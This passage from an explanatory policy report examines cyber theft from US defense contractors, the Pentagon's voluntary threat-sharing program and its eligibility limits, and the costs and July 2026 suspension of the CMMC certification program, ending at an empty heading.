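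Automation could make small firms more attractive targets. In November 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a suspected Chinese group had combined an automated attack tool with two open Chinese AI models. The group went after at least 19 organizations, including some in the US defense industry, semiconductor companies and civil-society groups, and got into or took data from 10 of them (Jones, 2026, *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*). An analyst at the company said that such tools let attackers hit more targets faster. If each attempt takes less effort, a shop with one useful drawing may become worth attacking. The published figures don't give the targets' sizes, so the effect on small firms is still a forecast.

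### The C-17 files

Some of the best-documented thefts were from very large companies. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, worked with hackers in China from October 2008 to March 2014 to steal data from American defense contractors. The US government said Chinese military officers took part. One of the hackers would break into a company's computers and email Su lists of the files and folders. Su chose which to steal and later translated some of the contents into Chinese. The group also wrote reports on the value of the stolen data for a department of the Chinese army's General Staff. Su admitted he had hoped to profit from the data, and in 2016 a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*.

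Boeing was one of the victims. Adam Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the hackers took some 630,000 files on Boeing's C-17 military transport, along with data on the F-35 and F-22 fighters. Courthouse News put the stolen data at 65 gigabytes, about twice as much as the thief took from the Australian subcontractor.

A thief who wants the design of a whole aircraft has good reason to attack the prime contractor that designs it, because the prime has the drawings of all the parts and of how they fit together, while a machine shop may have the drawing of one housing. Su could choose from the prime's own folders. To get the same collection from suppliers, he would have had to find hundreds of them, break into each and work out what was missing.

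The case is old, though, and primes may have improved their defenses since then and pushed attackers toward their suppliers, as Mandiant's account of the Iran-linked group suggests. The order of the cases fits this fairly well, since attackers breached Boeing before 2014 and the Australian subcontractor in 2016. But a few cases can't establish a trend, and the 2026 intrusion at a shipbuilder doesn't fit it.

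### RSA and Lockheed Martin

Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor for the F-35, used login tokens from RSA, a large security company. A token is a small device that shows a code that changes about every minute. The token and the customer's server each calculate the code from the same secret number, so a thief with that number could calculate it too.

In March 2011 attackers got into RSA with a deceptive email that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe software. RSA said the attackers had taken information about its tokens but declined to say exactly what, according to eWeek. In May attackers broke into Lockheed's network, and Lockheed called the RSA theft "a direct contributing factor". According to The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011), officials said the hackers had combined the stolen information with other techniques to work out the password of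 a contractor with access to Lockheed's systems.

ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reported that RSA's chairman confirmed the link in an open letter, although he called the intrusion an "attempted broader attack". eWeek, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that no information had been compromised. The case is therefore good evidence of how attackers can get in, but it isn't a known theft of weapons data.

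The RSA case supports the idea that a supplier can be the way into a prime, but not that the supplier is small or careless about security, since RSA's whole business was security. RSA was valuable to the attackers because so many organizations trusted its product. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the "Lockheed contractor" whose password the attackers worked out was a person or a company, or whether it was small.

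### The missing denominator

Comparing breach rates at small and large firms requires knowing how many firms of each size exist and how many were breached. Public estimates of the number of firms are rough, and there is hardly any usable public count of breaches.

The Pentagon assumes in its estimate that small firms make up 68% of the contractors that handle CUI. If 68% of breached contractors were also small, a small firm would be just as likely as a larger one to suffer a breach, so the figure would not show that small firms are the problem.

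In 2014, a Senate Armed Services Committee inquiry found that Chinese intruders had broken into contractors of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world, at least 20 times in a single year. The command knew of only two of the intrusions. The FBI had information on 15 and the Pentagon's cyber crime center on 10, according to eWeek's *Military Transport Companies Hit by a Score of Cyber-Attacks*. Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, said that transport companies, some of them small businesses, had not been able to protect their networks, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Investigation Finds Flaws in DoD’s Cyber Attack Reporting Procedures for Contractors*. The published summaries don't show how many of the 20 intrusions were at small businesses.

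Reporting rules have tightened since then, but gaps remained when GAO looked again in 2022. Contractors must report a cyber incident within three days of discovering it. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* found that their reports were often late or incomplete. The cyber crime center also didn't receive incident reports from the security teams that watch the connections between contractors and the Pentagon's network. Those teams filed in another system, and officials at the center told GAO they hadn't known about the reports.

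GAO found that 68% of the Pentagon's reports of incidents on its own networks from 2015 to 2021 also omitted how the attackers got in. If contractors' reports have the same gap, even someone with access to all of them couldn't tell how often attackers reached a large supplier through a small one.

The cyber crime center must compile a count of known thefts from contractors every year, so one should exist, but it has to be posted on a network for secret information, where the public can't read it. The published figures are of little help. GAO's 2026 report refers to thousands of foreign attempts a year to get classified information and technology from industry, but these include approaches to employees and abuse of business deals, and not every attempt leads to a theft.

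A firm also has to notice a theft before it can report it, and small firms probably notice a smaller share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of small firms and 1% of large firms report a theft in a year. If large firms detect four thefts in five and small firms only one in five, the true rates are 1.25% for large firms and 5% for small ones. Small firms would be four times as likely to lose data, but the reports would show no difference. Reports could instead overstate the risk at small firms if investigators look harder at them than at large firms, but the Australian case, where outsiders found the intruder, makes undetected theft at small firms the more likely problem.

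### The version of the claim that survives

Small suppliers could still account for most of the risk to a drawing even if each were safer than the prime. Suppose the prime and some of its suppliers hold the drawing, and the chance of a breach in a year is 10% for the prime and 3% for each supplier. If breaches are independent, the chance that at least one supplier is breached is about 11% with four suppliers, already higher than the prime's, and 60% with 30, as in the earlier calculation.

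The amount lost in each breach matters too. A breach at one of those suppliers might expose a few drawings, while a breach at the prime could expose the whole aircraft, as it largely did at Boeing. If ten shops lose the same drawing to the same thief, the last nine thefts reveal nothing new. A program that reduced the number of breached firms might therefore prevent few losses of secrets if it didn't improve security at the primes and the few suppliers that hold many secrets.

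As a group, small suppliers add many places from which a thief can take the same data. Many of them have weak defenses, and attackers have sometimes used a less secure partner to reach a better-defended company. This is enough to justify protecting small suppliers, but it doesn't show that attackers usually get in through a small firm, that thieves get most of their data from small firms, or that a given small firm is more likely than a prime contractor to suffer a breach.

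The Pentagon could test these stronger claims without naming victims. It would have to publish the number of known thefts by firm size and tier, alongside the number of firms in each group. Sorting the thefts by size would be fairly easy, but tier would be harder because the Pentagon doesn't know who most of its subcontractors are.

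## The Pentagon's threat-sharing program and the firms it left out

The Australian firm learned of its intruder months late, from strangers. Since 2008 the Pentagon has run a voluntary program, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program, meant to get warnings to American contractors sooner. It collects what each company learns from attacks and passes it to the others. For most of the program's history, only companies cleared to handle classified information could join, which excluded most small suppliers. A March 2024 rule removed that requirement. Two years later the program had about 1,300 member companies, out of perhaps 220,000 to 340,000 in the industry.

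### What a member gives and receives

A company joins by signing a standard agreement with the Pentagon and naming the employees who will deal with the program. The Pentagon's cyber crime center, DC3, runs the program day to day. Much of what it sends out consists of threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attacker that defenders can search for, such as an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file.

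In an invented example, a member that makes radar parts finds malicious software on an engineer's computer and sees that the software has been sending data to an unfamiliar internet address. The warning then travels in four steps:

1. The company reports the address to DC3 and uploads a copy of the software. (If the intruder may have reached covered defense information, the safeguarding clause requires a report anyway.)
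2. DC3's analysts take the software apart and look for the same attacker in government intelligence and in other companies' reports. They find three more addresses.
3. They remove anything that would identify the company and send all four addresses to the members.
4. Another member, which makes antennas, blocks the addresses at its firewall and searches its records of past traffic for them. If one of its computers contacted an address last month, its staff disconnect the computer and investigate.

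*Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, a 2026 presentation by Kalka, director of the program's operations, counts 131,000 indicators and 1,260 reports for fiscal year 2025. The reports cover particular attackers, the technologies they want and the flaws they are already exploiting, according to DC3's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)*. Members can also have suspicious files analyzed and meet government analysts, and they don't have to act on anything they receive.

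The program's benefit is hard to estimate. Kalka says that 95% of its threat data isn't commercially available, but that doesn't show how useful the data is. He also credits a related service, in which vetted researchers look for flaws in contractors' public systems, with saving about $1.3 billion. That figure comes from multiplying the 128 flaws that companies fixed in 2025 by $10.22 million, his figure for the average cost of a data breach. This assumes that every one of those flaws would otherwise have led to a breach of average cost, which is very unlikely.

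The program's sharing rule can also keep warnings from reaching lower-tier subcontractors. A member may share the indicators only inside its own company, with US citizens who need them, unless the government gives written permission to go further. If DC3 warns a prime about an attacker targeting makers of fin actuators, the prime can't forward the warning to its own actuator supplier, or to the machine shop that cuts the housings, without that permission.

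This restriction dates from the program's first rule, in which the Department of Defense (2012) explained that an attacker might already be inside a member's network. An attacker who sees the list can switch to new addresses, which makes the list useless to everyone. The worry is reasonable, and the risk grows with membership. At the hypothetical 3% chance of a breach per firm per year used earlier, 1,000 members would have about 30 breaches a year and 8,000 would have about 240. But the lists were never very safe even with 1,000 members, and restricting them may leave the firms most in need of a warning without one.

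### Who could join

When the Department of Defense turned the program from a pilot into a permanent one in 2012, a company had to meet six conditions:

- a facility clearance, with approval to store information classified Secret
- an account for handling the government's communications security material
- access to the Pentagon's secure voice and data systems
- digital certificates for exchanging encrypted messages
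- a computer system that held covered defense information
- a signed agreement

The department planned for 750 members within three years, so it wasn't designing a program for tens of thousands of small suppliers.

These conditions were strange for a program meant to protect unclassified information on unclassified networks. Commenters asked whether they were too restrictive. The Department of Defense (2013) answered that the conditions protected the information the government gives to members, and left them unchanged. This was a good reason to restrict access to classified information but a weaker one for restricting access to the program's unclassified warnings, because the department could have required a clearance only for the classified material.

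The program widened its eligibility in two stages. In October 2015 it opened to any cleared contractor, a change the Federal Register (2016) published in final form a year later. Members no longer needed secure equipment, which cost about $4,500 to set up, unless they wanted to receive classified reports electronically. In a March 2024 rule, the Department of Defense (2024) dropped the clearance requirement for everything except the classified reports. Any contractor that runs a system holding covered defense information can now join, and DC3 confirmed in its April 2026 invitation to new members that this includes subcontractors.

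The department attributed the change to the gap in eligibility, feedback from firms that wanted to join and couldn't, a vulnerable supply chain and a pervasive threat. It added that smaller contractors generally have fewer resources for security, which may give adversaries a way to reach critical information. It also hoped that having more members would bring in more reports of attacks.

The Department of Defense cited the growth in applications, from 80 in 2016 to 266 in 2022, as evidence of demand. The share from ineligible firms rose from 10% to 45%, or from 8 firms to about 120. That is still very few compared with the 68,000 firms that the department expected to become eligible. But most of those firms had no reason to apply to a program they couldn't join, so the number of applications is a poor measure of how many wanted to join.

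The new rule still leaves out firms that hold no covered defense information. One commenter wanted the program to admit all contractors that provide operationally critical support, whatever data they hold. The department declined and said it would refer ineligible applicants to other agencies. The packing-crate maker from the earlier example therefore can't join, even though an attacker could use its email account to reach a prime contractor.

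### How much of the industry the program covers

The table compares the program's figures with the Pentagon's two estimates of the size of the defense industrial base, one from 2024 (220,000 firms) and one from 2025 (about 338,000).

| Group | Firms | Share of 220,000 | Share of 338,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible in 2012 | 2,650 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Eligible in 2015 | 8,500 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Eligible in 2022 | 12,000 | 5.5% | 3.6% |
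| Eligible since April 2024 | 80,000 | 36% | 24% |
| Members before the 2024 rule | about 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Members in May 2026 | about 1,300 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Members forecast for the ninth year | 8,000 | 3.6% | 2.4% |

The shares for 2012 and 2015 are the roughest, because the industry may have been a different size then. The 80,000 figure is also uncertain. It is the Department of Defense's upper estimate of how many contractors could be subject to the safeguarding clause's reporting duty, and the department notes that having the clause in a contract doesn't prove that a firm received any covered information. But the department's 2025 forecast for certification implies that about 128,000 firms will handle CUI, so 80,000 may be too low. In 2024, the department said it was still working out how to identify which contractors hold this data.

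The whole industry is also a slightly unfair basis for comparison, since many of its firms hold nothing the program is meant to protect. Of the 80,000 firms under the clause, 12,000 (15%) could join before 2024. The other 85% had to report their own intrusions to the Pentagon but couldn't get its warnings about intrusions at other firms.

It is hard to establish whether the program favored large firms, because Kalka lists large, mid-sized and small contractors among the members without saying how many there were of each. If 68% of the 80,000 firms are small, as the Pentagon assumes for the industry as a whole, there are 54,400 small firms. Only 12,000 firms were eligible, so even if all of them had been small, 78% of small firms would have been unable to join.

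The same calculation shows that at least 53% of the larger firms couldn't join either. So if the 68% is about right, the old rules kept out most firms, both small and large. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, says smaller contractors were less likely to meet the conditions, which is very plausible, but it gives no figures.

### Why small firms were less likely to join

Until 2024, the program's clearance requirement was the one barrier a typical machine shop could not overcome through effort, because a shop that works only from unclassified drawings has no grounds for a clearance.

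Money was a much smaller obstacle. The Federal Register priced a certificate at about $175 and a year's membership, including five incident reports, at $1,045. In 2024 the Department of Defense estimated that five voluntary reports would cost $1,089 a year in staff time and that sending someone to four day-long meetings would cost $3,485. Even a small shop could probably afford these amounts, and the meetings were optional.

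But the estimates value that time at the pay of an information security analyst, $108.92 an hour with overhead, which assumes the company employs one or someone similar. The paperwork had the same problem. In 2012 the Department of Defense expected a member to name three to ten contacts, among them its chief executive, chief information officer, chief information security officer, general counsel, chief privacy officer and security officer, "or their equivalents". In a company with twenty employees, the owner may fill all six roles. The 2024 rule dropped the expected number of contacts, partly because smaller companies might want fewer.

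The 2024 rule removed the certificate as a condition for membership, and Inside Government Contracts reported that contractors no longer needed one. Yet Kalka still lists it as a condition in 2026. The likely reason is that DC3 sends much of its information by encrypted email, which members need the certificate to read.

Using the indicators requires staff time as well as a certificate. They arrive at a rate of 131,000 a year, or about 2,500 a week. Someone has to load them into the firewall or monitoring software, search old records for matches and decide what each match means. Many matches will be harmless, because an attacker may have rented space on a server that also hosts ordinary websites. If, to use invented numbers, 1% of a week's indicators match something innocent on the shop's network and each match takes 20 minutes to check, the 25 matches would take more than eight hours. A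 prime can give the job to a dedicated team, but the shop would lose one person for a day every week, mostly to checking harmless matches.

A shop that keeps no record of its network traffic couldn't do the search. The Australian firm's one IT employee probably wouldn't have read a list of 2,500 addresses, even if one had belonged to the intruder.

The last obstacle is that the Pentagon can't invite lower-tier subcontractors directly, because it has no contract with them and often no list of them. In 2024 the Department of Defense planned to publicize the program through press releases, conferences, talks and digital media. These reach companies that follow defense news, but the owner of a machine shop that does a fifth of its business in missile parts may never see them. Flow-down clauses impose security duties on the shop even if no one at the Pentagon knows it exists. They don't make it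 a member of the program, so each firm has to hear of the program and apply for itself.

### Two years after the clearance condition ended

The 2024 rule removed the clearance requirement, which provided a rough test of which obstacle mattered most in keeping small firms out. If it had been the clearance requirement, membership should have risen quickly afterward.

The Department of Defense expected membership to grow fairly slowly, by about 800 firms a year, to 1,780 in the first year, 2,580 in the second and 8,000 by the ninth. It assumed that 10% of eligible firms would eventually join, based on past participation of about 1,000 firms out of 12,000, or 8%. That assumption was generous, because cleared contractors are used to dealing with the government about security and many of the newly eligible firms are not.

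Growth has been much slower than forecast. DC3's *Partnership Ecosystem* reported more than 1,200 industry partners in April 2026, two years after the rule took effect. The following month, *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) reported 1,300 member companies, about half the forecast for the second year. The program had gained about 300 members, while the department had expected it to gain about 1,600.

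The rule may not have sped up enrollment. The program gained 300 members in two years, or 150 a year, but it had already received about 146 applications from eligible firms in 2022, when only cleared contractors could join. At 150 a year, it would take about 45 more years to reach 8,000 members.

But Host also reported that DC3 had stopped admitting new contractors for a "brief pause", without giving its dates or reason. Some firms may have wanted to join and found the program closed, so the slow growth is weaker evidence of a lack of interest. It also doesn't show which of the remaining obstacles matters most. The public counts don't separate members by size or tier, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 300 are small firms. Some or all of them could be cleared contractors that were eligible all along.

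DC3 was also cutting costs during this period. *The Death of DIBNet*, by the security company Hive Systems, reports that in June 2025 DC3 closed DIBNet, the website through which contractors reported incidents. It covers only the effect on reporting. But a year before the closure, the Department of Defense had called DIBNet the main channel for distributing threat information and had just given it a feed that members' software could read directly. In 2026, Kalka listed encrypted email as a main way of sharing and described automated sharing as "in development". If the feed closed with the website, members have more to do by hand, which is hardest for firms without staff to do it.

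DC3 also runs an automatic service that comes closer to what a small firm needs. It collects logs from members' firewalls, scores the threats in them and blocks the high-scoring ones without waiting for anyone at the company to act. Kalka reports that it covers more than 350 firewalls and blocks 46,000 threats a month, or roughly 130 per firewall. Many of these are probably routine probes of the kind every firewall receives, so the total is not a count of thefts prevented. Still, the service gives some protection to a firm without an analyst. If each firewall belongs to a different company, it reaches about a quarter of the members and 0.4% of the firms eligible to join.

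A small firm can also have an outside IT company handle the indicators, if the government approves that company. One provider that looks after 50 machine shops could then handle the indicators for all of them, which none could do alone. But each shop would first have to become a member, and the provider would need approval for each one.

Adding more small members may also bring in fewer reports than the Pentagon hopes. In its forecast, the Department of Defense assumes that every member will send five voluntary reports a year, or 40,000 in total once there are 8,000 members. Firms that seldom notice attacks on their own networks are unlikely to send five a year.

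## Security clauses for subcontractors and the suspended certification program

Unlike the sharing program, which is voluntary, the safeguarding clause binds any firm that signs a subcontract containing it, including a machine shop unknown to the Pentagon. For years the Pentagon mostly took firms' word that they complied. It then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check them. In July 2026 it suspended the main part of that program, four months before many contractors would have needed an outside assessment to compete for work.

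### How the clause reaches the machine shop

Flow-down requires a decision at every tier. Before the prime sends the actuator drawing to the component maker, it has to decide whether the drawing still counts as covered defense information, because the clause must go into the subcontract only if it does. The component maker has to make the same decision before it hires the machine shop, and so does the shop before it hires a plating company.

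One wrong decision can keep the security clauses from reaching subcontractors further down the chain. If the component maker redraws the housing on its own template and leaves off the CUI marking, the shop may get the same dimensions with an ordinary purchase order that has no security terms.

A firm under the clause has to meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They include staff training, a second proof of identity at login, and monitoring for risks, and Pentagon contractors that handle CUI have had to follow them since 2017, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Several address failings like those at the Australian firm. Others require paperwork, such as a written plan describing the firm's systems and how it protects them. NIST issued a newer version in May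 2024, but the Pentagon still uses Revision 2.

If the machine shop finds an intruder who may have reached the drawing, it has three days to report to the Pentagon. It must also give the report's number to the customer directly above it, here the component maker, but it doesn't have to send the report to the prime. The Pentagon may therefore learn of a theft at the shop before the prime does, even though the drawing belongs to the prime's program.

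The prime also has trouble checking the shop beforehand. Since late 2020, firms under the clause have had to score themselves against the 110 requirements, and the scores go into a Pentagon database, under a companion clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). A prime can't look up another company's score, so it has to ask for it. It can only ask the machine shop if it knows the shop exists, and suppliers often don't disclose the names of their own suppliers, as witnesses told the Senate in 2019.

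### What auditors found when they looked

The Department of Defense's *NIST Requirement Notice* describes three kinds of assessment, and the Pentagon has more confidence in the results of deeper checks. Self-assessment is the shallowest kind, and government assessors carry out the other two. The few times officials have checked contractors and published the results, they have found serious gaps.

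In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general looked at contractors' security at the request of the Secretary of Defense. The auditors picked 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million but could evaluate only nine of them, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) from NDIA, a defense trade association. Burgan wrote that the auditors identified weaknesses at ten. Either way, the sample is too small to show how common such weaknesses are across the industry. Some of the contractors didn't use a second proof of identity at login, and some didn't properly document or track security incidents. The more important finding was that the Pentagon had no process for verifying that contractors complied. In May 2025, a government website still listed two recommendations from the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified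 Information* (2019) as open.

Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents to the Pentagon's cyber crime center between March 2015 and June 2018, which was one reason for the audit. That is about six a month, from perhaps tens of thousands of firms whose contracts included the clause. Incidents may have been rare, but the weak controls make it more likely that firms missed many or didn't report them.

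A later audit of ten universities and other research contractors found that all ten had violated the NIST requirements, according to CSIS. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) warned that such problems could go undetected because the new rule on self-assessment didn't apply to contracts already in force.

These audits are good evidence that self-declared compliance was unreliable, but they examined only research institutions and firms with their own Pentagon contracts. They aren't evidence about lower-tier suppliers such as machine shops, which are harder for an inspector general to reach.

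Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check*, an older study by a security vendor, comes closer to a comparison by size. It reports assessments of contractors that knew about the clause and wanted to comply. On average they had put 39% of the requirements in place, or about 43 of the 110, and none had all of them. Large companies had nearly 60%, so the other firms must have averaged less than 39%. This supports the view that smaller contractors have weaker defenses, although the study measures missing controls rather than thefts, and firms that pay a vendor for an assessment may not be typical.

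*2026 State of The Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a survey of 302 contractors commissioned by the compliance vendor CyberSheath, put their average self-assessed score at 51 out of 110. A firm starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for each missing requirement, depending on its importance, and the score can fall well below zero. A firm with 51 points could have 13 mostly serious gaps or about 50 mostly minor ones. Scores reached a record high, but contractors' confidence in them fell to the lowest in the study's history, as *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) also reported.

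Outside assessments are a rough test of whether firms judge themselves correctly. In a contractor survey reported by MeriTalk, 63% of assessed firms said they passed on the first attempt, though 97% had used an outside provider or adviser to prepare. Firms are unlikely to pay for an assessment they expect to fail, so more than a third of these firms probably thought they were ready when they weren't. Some may have failed because of their documents rather than missing protections.

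The main deterrent to a false score is the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover money from contractors that knowingly make false claims. MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation $875,000 in recent settlements, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*. A firm can be liable even if nobody has stolen anything from it. But the law deters less when a false score is unlikely to be discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine shop would lose $500,000 if its false score were discovered, and that the chance of discovery is 1 in 50. The expected penalty is $10,000, which is probably less than the missing controls would cost. The law also doesn't punish an owner who honestly misread a requirement.

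### CMMC's three levels

Congress ordered the Pentagon in 2019 to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for the industry, and the Pentagon began building the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Companies complained about the complexity and cost of the first version, and the Pentagon announced a simpler one in 2021. Its three levels depend on how sensitive the information a contractor handles is, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

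| Level | Information the firm handles | Security requirements | Who assesses the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The firm itself or, for defense-related CUI, an approved outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI tied to critical programs or high-value assets | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

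Firms at Levels 2 and 3 must also affirm every year that they still comply. The program added few new security duties for CUI, since the 110 requirements at Level 2 are the ones in the safeguarding clause, but it did add someone to check that firms meet them.

The Pentagon office making the purchase chooses the level, and a bidder must reach it by the time of the award. A subcontractor's level depends on the information it will receive. Under the program rule in the Federal Register (2024), if the prime's contract requires an outside Level 2 assessment, every subcontractor that will hold CUI for that contract needs one too. The machine shop with the actuator drawing would therefore need the same certificate as the prime. The packing-crate maker could assess itself at Level 1 if it has only federal contract information.

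CSIS reports that primes and government buyers have increasingly asked for Level 2 even from small subcontractors whose current work doesn't involve CUI. A prime may not know which suppliers will need CUI next year, and it bears the risk if one of them turns out to be unqualified. It also doesn't pay directly for the supplier's certificate, so requiring more than necessary costs it little.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the program in four phases:

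- **Phase I** began on 10 November 2025 and added self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 to new contracts.
- **Phase II**, due on 10 November 2026, would have made an outside assessment a condition for many contracts involving CUI.
- **Phase III**, due in November 2027, would have added the government assessments for Level 3.
- **Phase IV**, due in November 2028, would have applied the program to all contracts it covers.

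An outside assessor would read the shop's policies and technical records, interview its staff and test some of its protections. A shop that had reported keeping network logs would have to show some of them to the assessor.

### What it would cost a shop with $2 million in defense sales

Published estimates of the cost differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars, mostly because they count different things. The Pentagon estimated an initial outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000. Of that, $31,000 goes to the assessor, and the rest is the company's own time and expense in preparing, gathering documents and taking part. The estimate leaves out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because the Pentagon assumed the company already met them.

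The SBA (2026), the federal agency for small businesses, estimated the total cost of compliance at up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

The table applies these figures to a hypothetical machine shop with $2 million a year in defense sales. It spreads each cost over three years, because a certificate lasts that long.

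| Estimate | Total | Per year | Share of yearly defense sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: assessor's fee alone | $31,000 | $10,300 | 0.5% |
| Pentagon: whole outside assessment | $102,000 | $34,000 | 1.7% |
| SBA: self-assessment, with controls | $388,600 | $129,500 | 6.5% |
| SBA: outside assessment, with controls | $593,800 | $197,900 | 9.9% |

If the shop keeps a tenth of its defense sales as profit, it earns $200,000 a year from them. The assessment would take about a sixth of that profit by the Pentagon's figure and nearly all of it by the SBA's.

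The right estimate depends on the shop's history. A shop that has held CUI since 2017 and implemented the controls it promised has already paid for them, so certification adds only the cost of the assessment. A shop that signed the clause and ignored it faces the full cost, though mostly for work it had already agreed to do. For a company that has never done military work, the entire cost comes from new obligations. The SBA's totals are therefore a fair measure of the barrier to newcomers but exaggerate what CMMC itself adds for established suppliers.

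Based on the SBA's figures, suspending outside assessments would also leave most of the cost in place. The difference between its two totals is $205,200, or 35% of the higher one, so a shop that returns to self-assessment would still pay the other 65%.

Even that 35% is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's estimate. The 110 requirements are the same whoever checks them, so the two SBA totals should differ by no more than the cost of the outside assessment, about $102,000. The actual gap is twice that, and the SBA's news release doesn't give a breakdown. Firms that expect an outside assessor may buy more software and advice, or may implement requirements they would otherwise have counted as met. If the second explanation accounts for much of the gap, the extra spending improves security.

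Market prices fall between the official estimates. *Three Ways to Fix CMMC For Small Businesses*, published by Fractional CISO, which sells security advice, gives $30,000 to $75,000 as a common range for the assessor's fee and $50,000 to $200,000 for a small contractor's first year at Level 2. One contractor paid $40,000 just for a practice assessment, according to ExecutiveGov, and a company that fails the actual assessment has to pay for another.

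The burden grows as defense sales shrink, because much of the cost is fixed. By the Pentagon's estimate, a shop with $200,000 a year in defense sales would spend 17% of them on the assessment alone, and it might sensibly give up the work. Established suppliers can try to recover the cost by charging more, since rivals that handle CUI face similar bills. A newcomer bidding for a fixed-price contract has to pay before it has won any work. A shop can cut its costs by handling CUI in a shared enclave instead of securing its whole network.

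### What the Pentagon suspended on 13 July 2026

The Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later milestones. Its contracting officers may now require only self-assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Offices that had asked for outside assessments early had to remove that condition from open solicitations. The Pentagon hadn't warned the Cyber AB, which authorizes the assessors, according to Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026).

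The security duties themselves didn't change. TrustedSec's *CMMC Is Not Cancelled* lists what remains in force:

- the basic requirements for protecting federal contract information
- the safeguarding clause, including its duty to report breaches
- the duty to score compliance with NIST SP 800-171 and submit the score
- CMMC self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2
- penalties for false claims about any of these

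The Pentagon can still send its own assessors to selected contractors. Prime contractors can also keep asking suppliers for outside certificates. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, expected some prime contractors to do so needlessly because they misunderstood the program or the announcement.

A task force from across the Pentagon got 60 days to review CMMC. Officials wouldn't rule out canceling the program, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

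### The case for suspending it

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said "prohibitive compliance costs, severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity, and complex regulatory timelines" were driving small businesses and newcomers away from Pentagon contracts, MeriTalk reported. In the memo ordering the suspension, she called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industrial base quickly (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*).

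The shortage of assessors is the best supported of her reasons. The SBA said that about 100 approved assessors would have had to serve more than 120,000 small businesses, which makes the shortage look worse than it was. The 100 are assessment companies, not people, and some of the 120,000 businesses could have assessed themselves. GAO counted 92 such companies in December 2025, with 633 certified assessors among them. But the shortage was still severe. Suppose that assessors work in teams of three, that each team completes one assessment a week for 50 weeks a year, and that 100,000 firms need a certificate:

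633 ÷ 3 × 50 ≈ 10,500 assessments a year

At that rate, the first round would take nine and a half years. Because certificates expire after three years, fewer than a third of the firms could hold a valid one at any time. Keeping all 100,000 certified would take roughly 2,000 assessors. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) similarly said the program needed thousands.

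The program wouldn't have needed that many at once, because Phase II applied to new contracts and the rollout ran until late 2028. By GAO's count, another 28 assessment companies were also at some stage of approval. Still, Davies was probably right that there were too few assessors for November 2026, when a shop could have lost work only because it was waiting for a certification appointment.

GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon hadn't properly planned for this. Program officials told GAO that they could waive the assessments if necessary. GAO answered that waivers wouldn't fix the underlying problems and that using them often could undermine the program's purpose. Under a Pentagon memo, waivers also weren't appropriate for work that required cleared contractors, so those contractors' suppliers would have needed certificates no matter how long the wait.

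A shortage of assessors is a better argument for a slower schedule than for an open-ended suspension, though. People train as assessors because they expect to get work. With no date for Phase II, they have less reason to start training, and the shortage could be just as bad when the program resumes.

There is less evidence that firms were leaving. The SBA said the program's pressures had caused many firms to leave or consider leaving defense work. It said it had heard this directly from small businesses, but it gave no number. In March GAO listed the loss of small businesses as a possible outcome. That month the SBA Office of Advocacy was still asking small firms what certification had actually cost them, in a discussion invitation titled *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2026). Given the likely costs, some shops with few defense sales had probably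 left or would have, but nobody has published how many or what they made.

Losing suppliers could also make drawings safer, since fewer firms would hold each one. But the Pentagon wants more suppliers so that it can produce weapons faster. Production was the main argument Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, made when he announced the suspension with Davies. He said the suspension would keep companies in the industry "at a time when we need them most" (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

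In September Davies made two more criticisms of the program's design, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. She said that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a manufacturing line running during an attack. This is a real gap, since one reason to attack a supplier is to stop production. She also said that an assessment shows a firm's security only at one point in time. A shop could pass in January and stop updating its software by June. But the same objection applies to the self-assessments that the Pentagon kept. At Level 2 these are also valid for three years, and nobody checks them.

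### The case against suspending it

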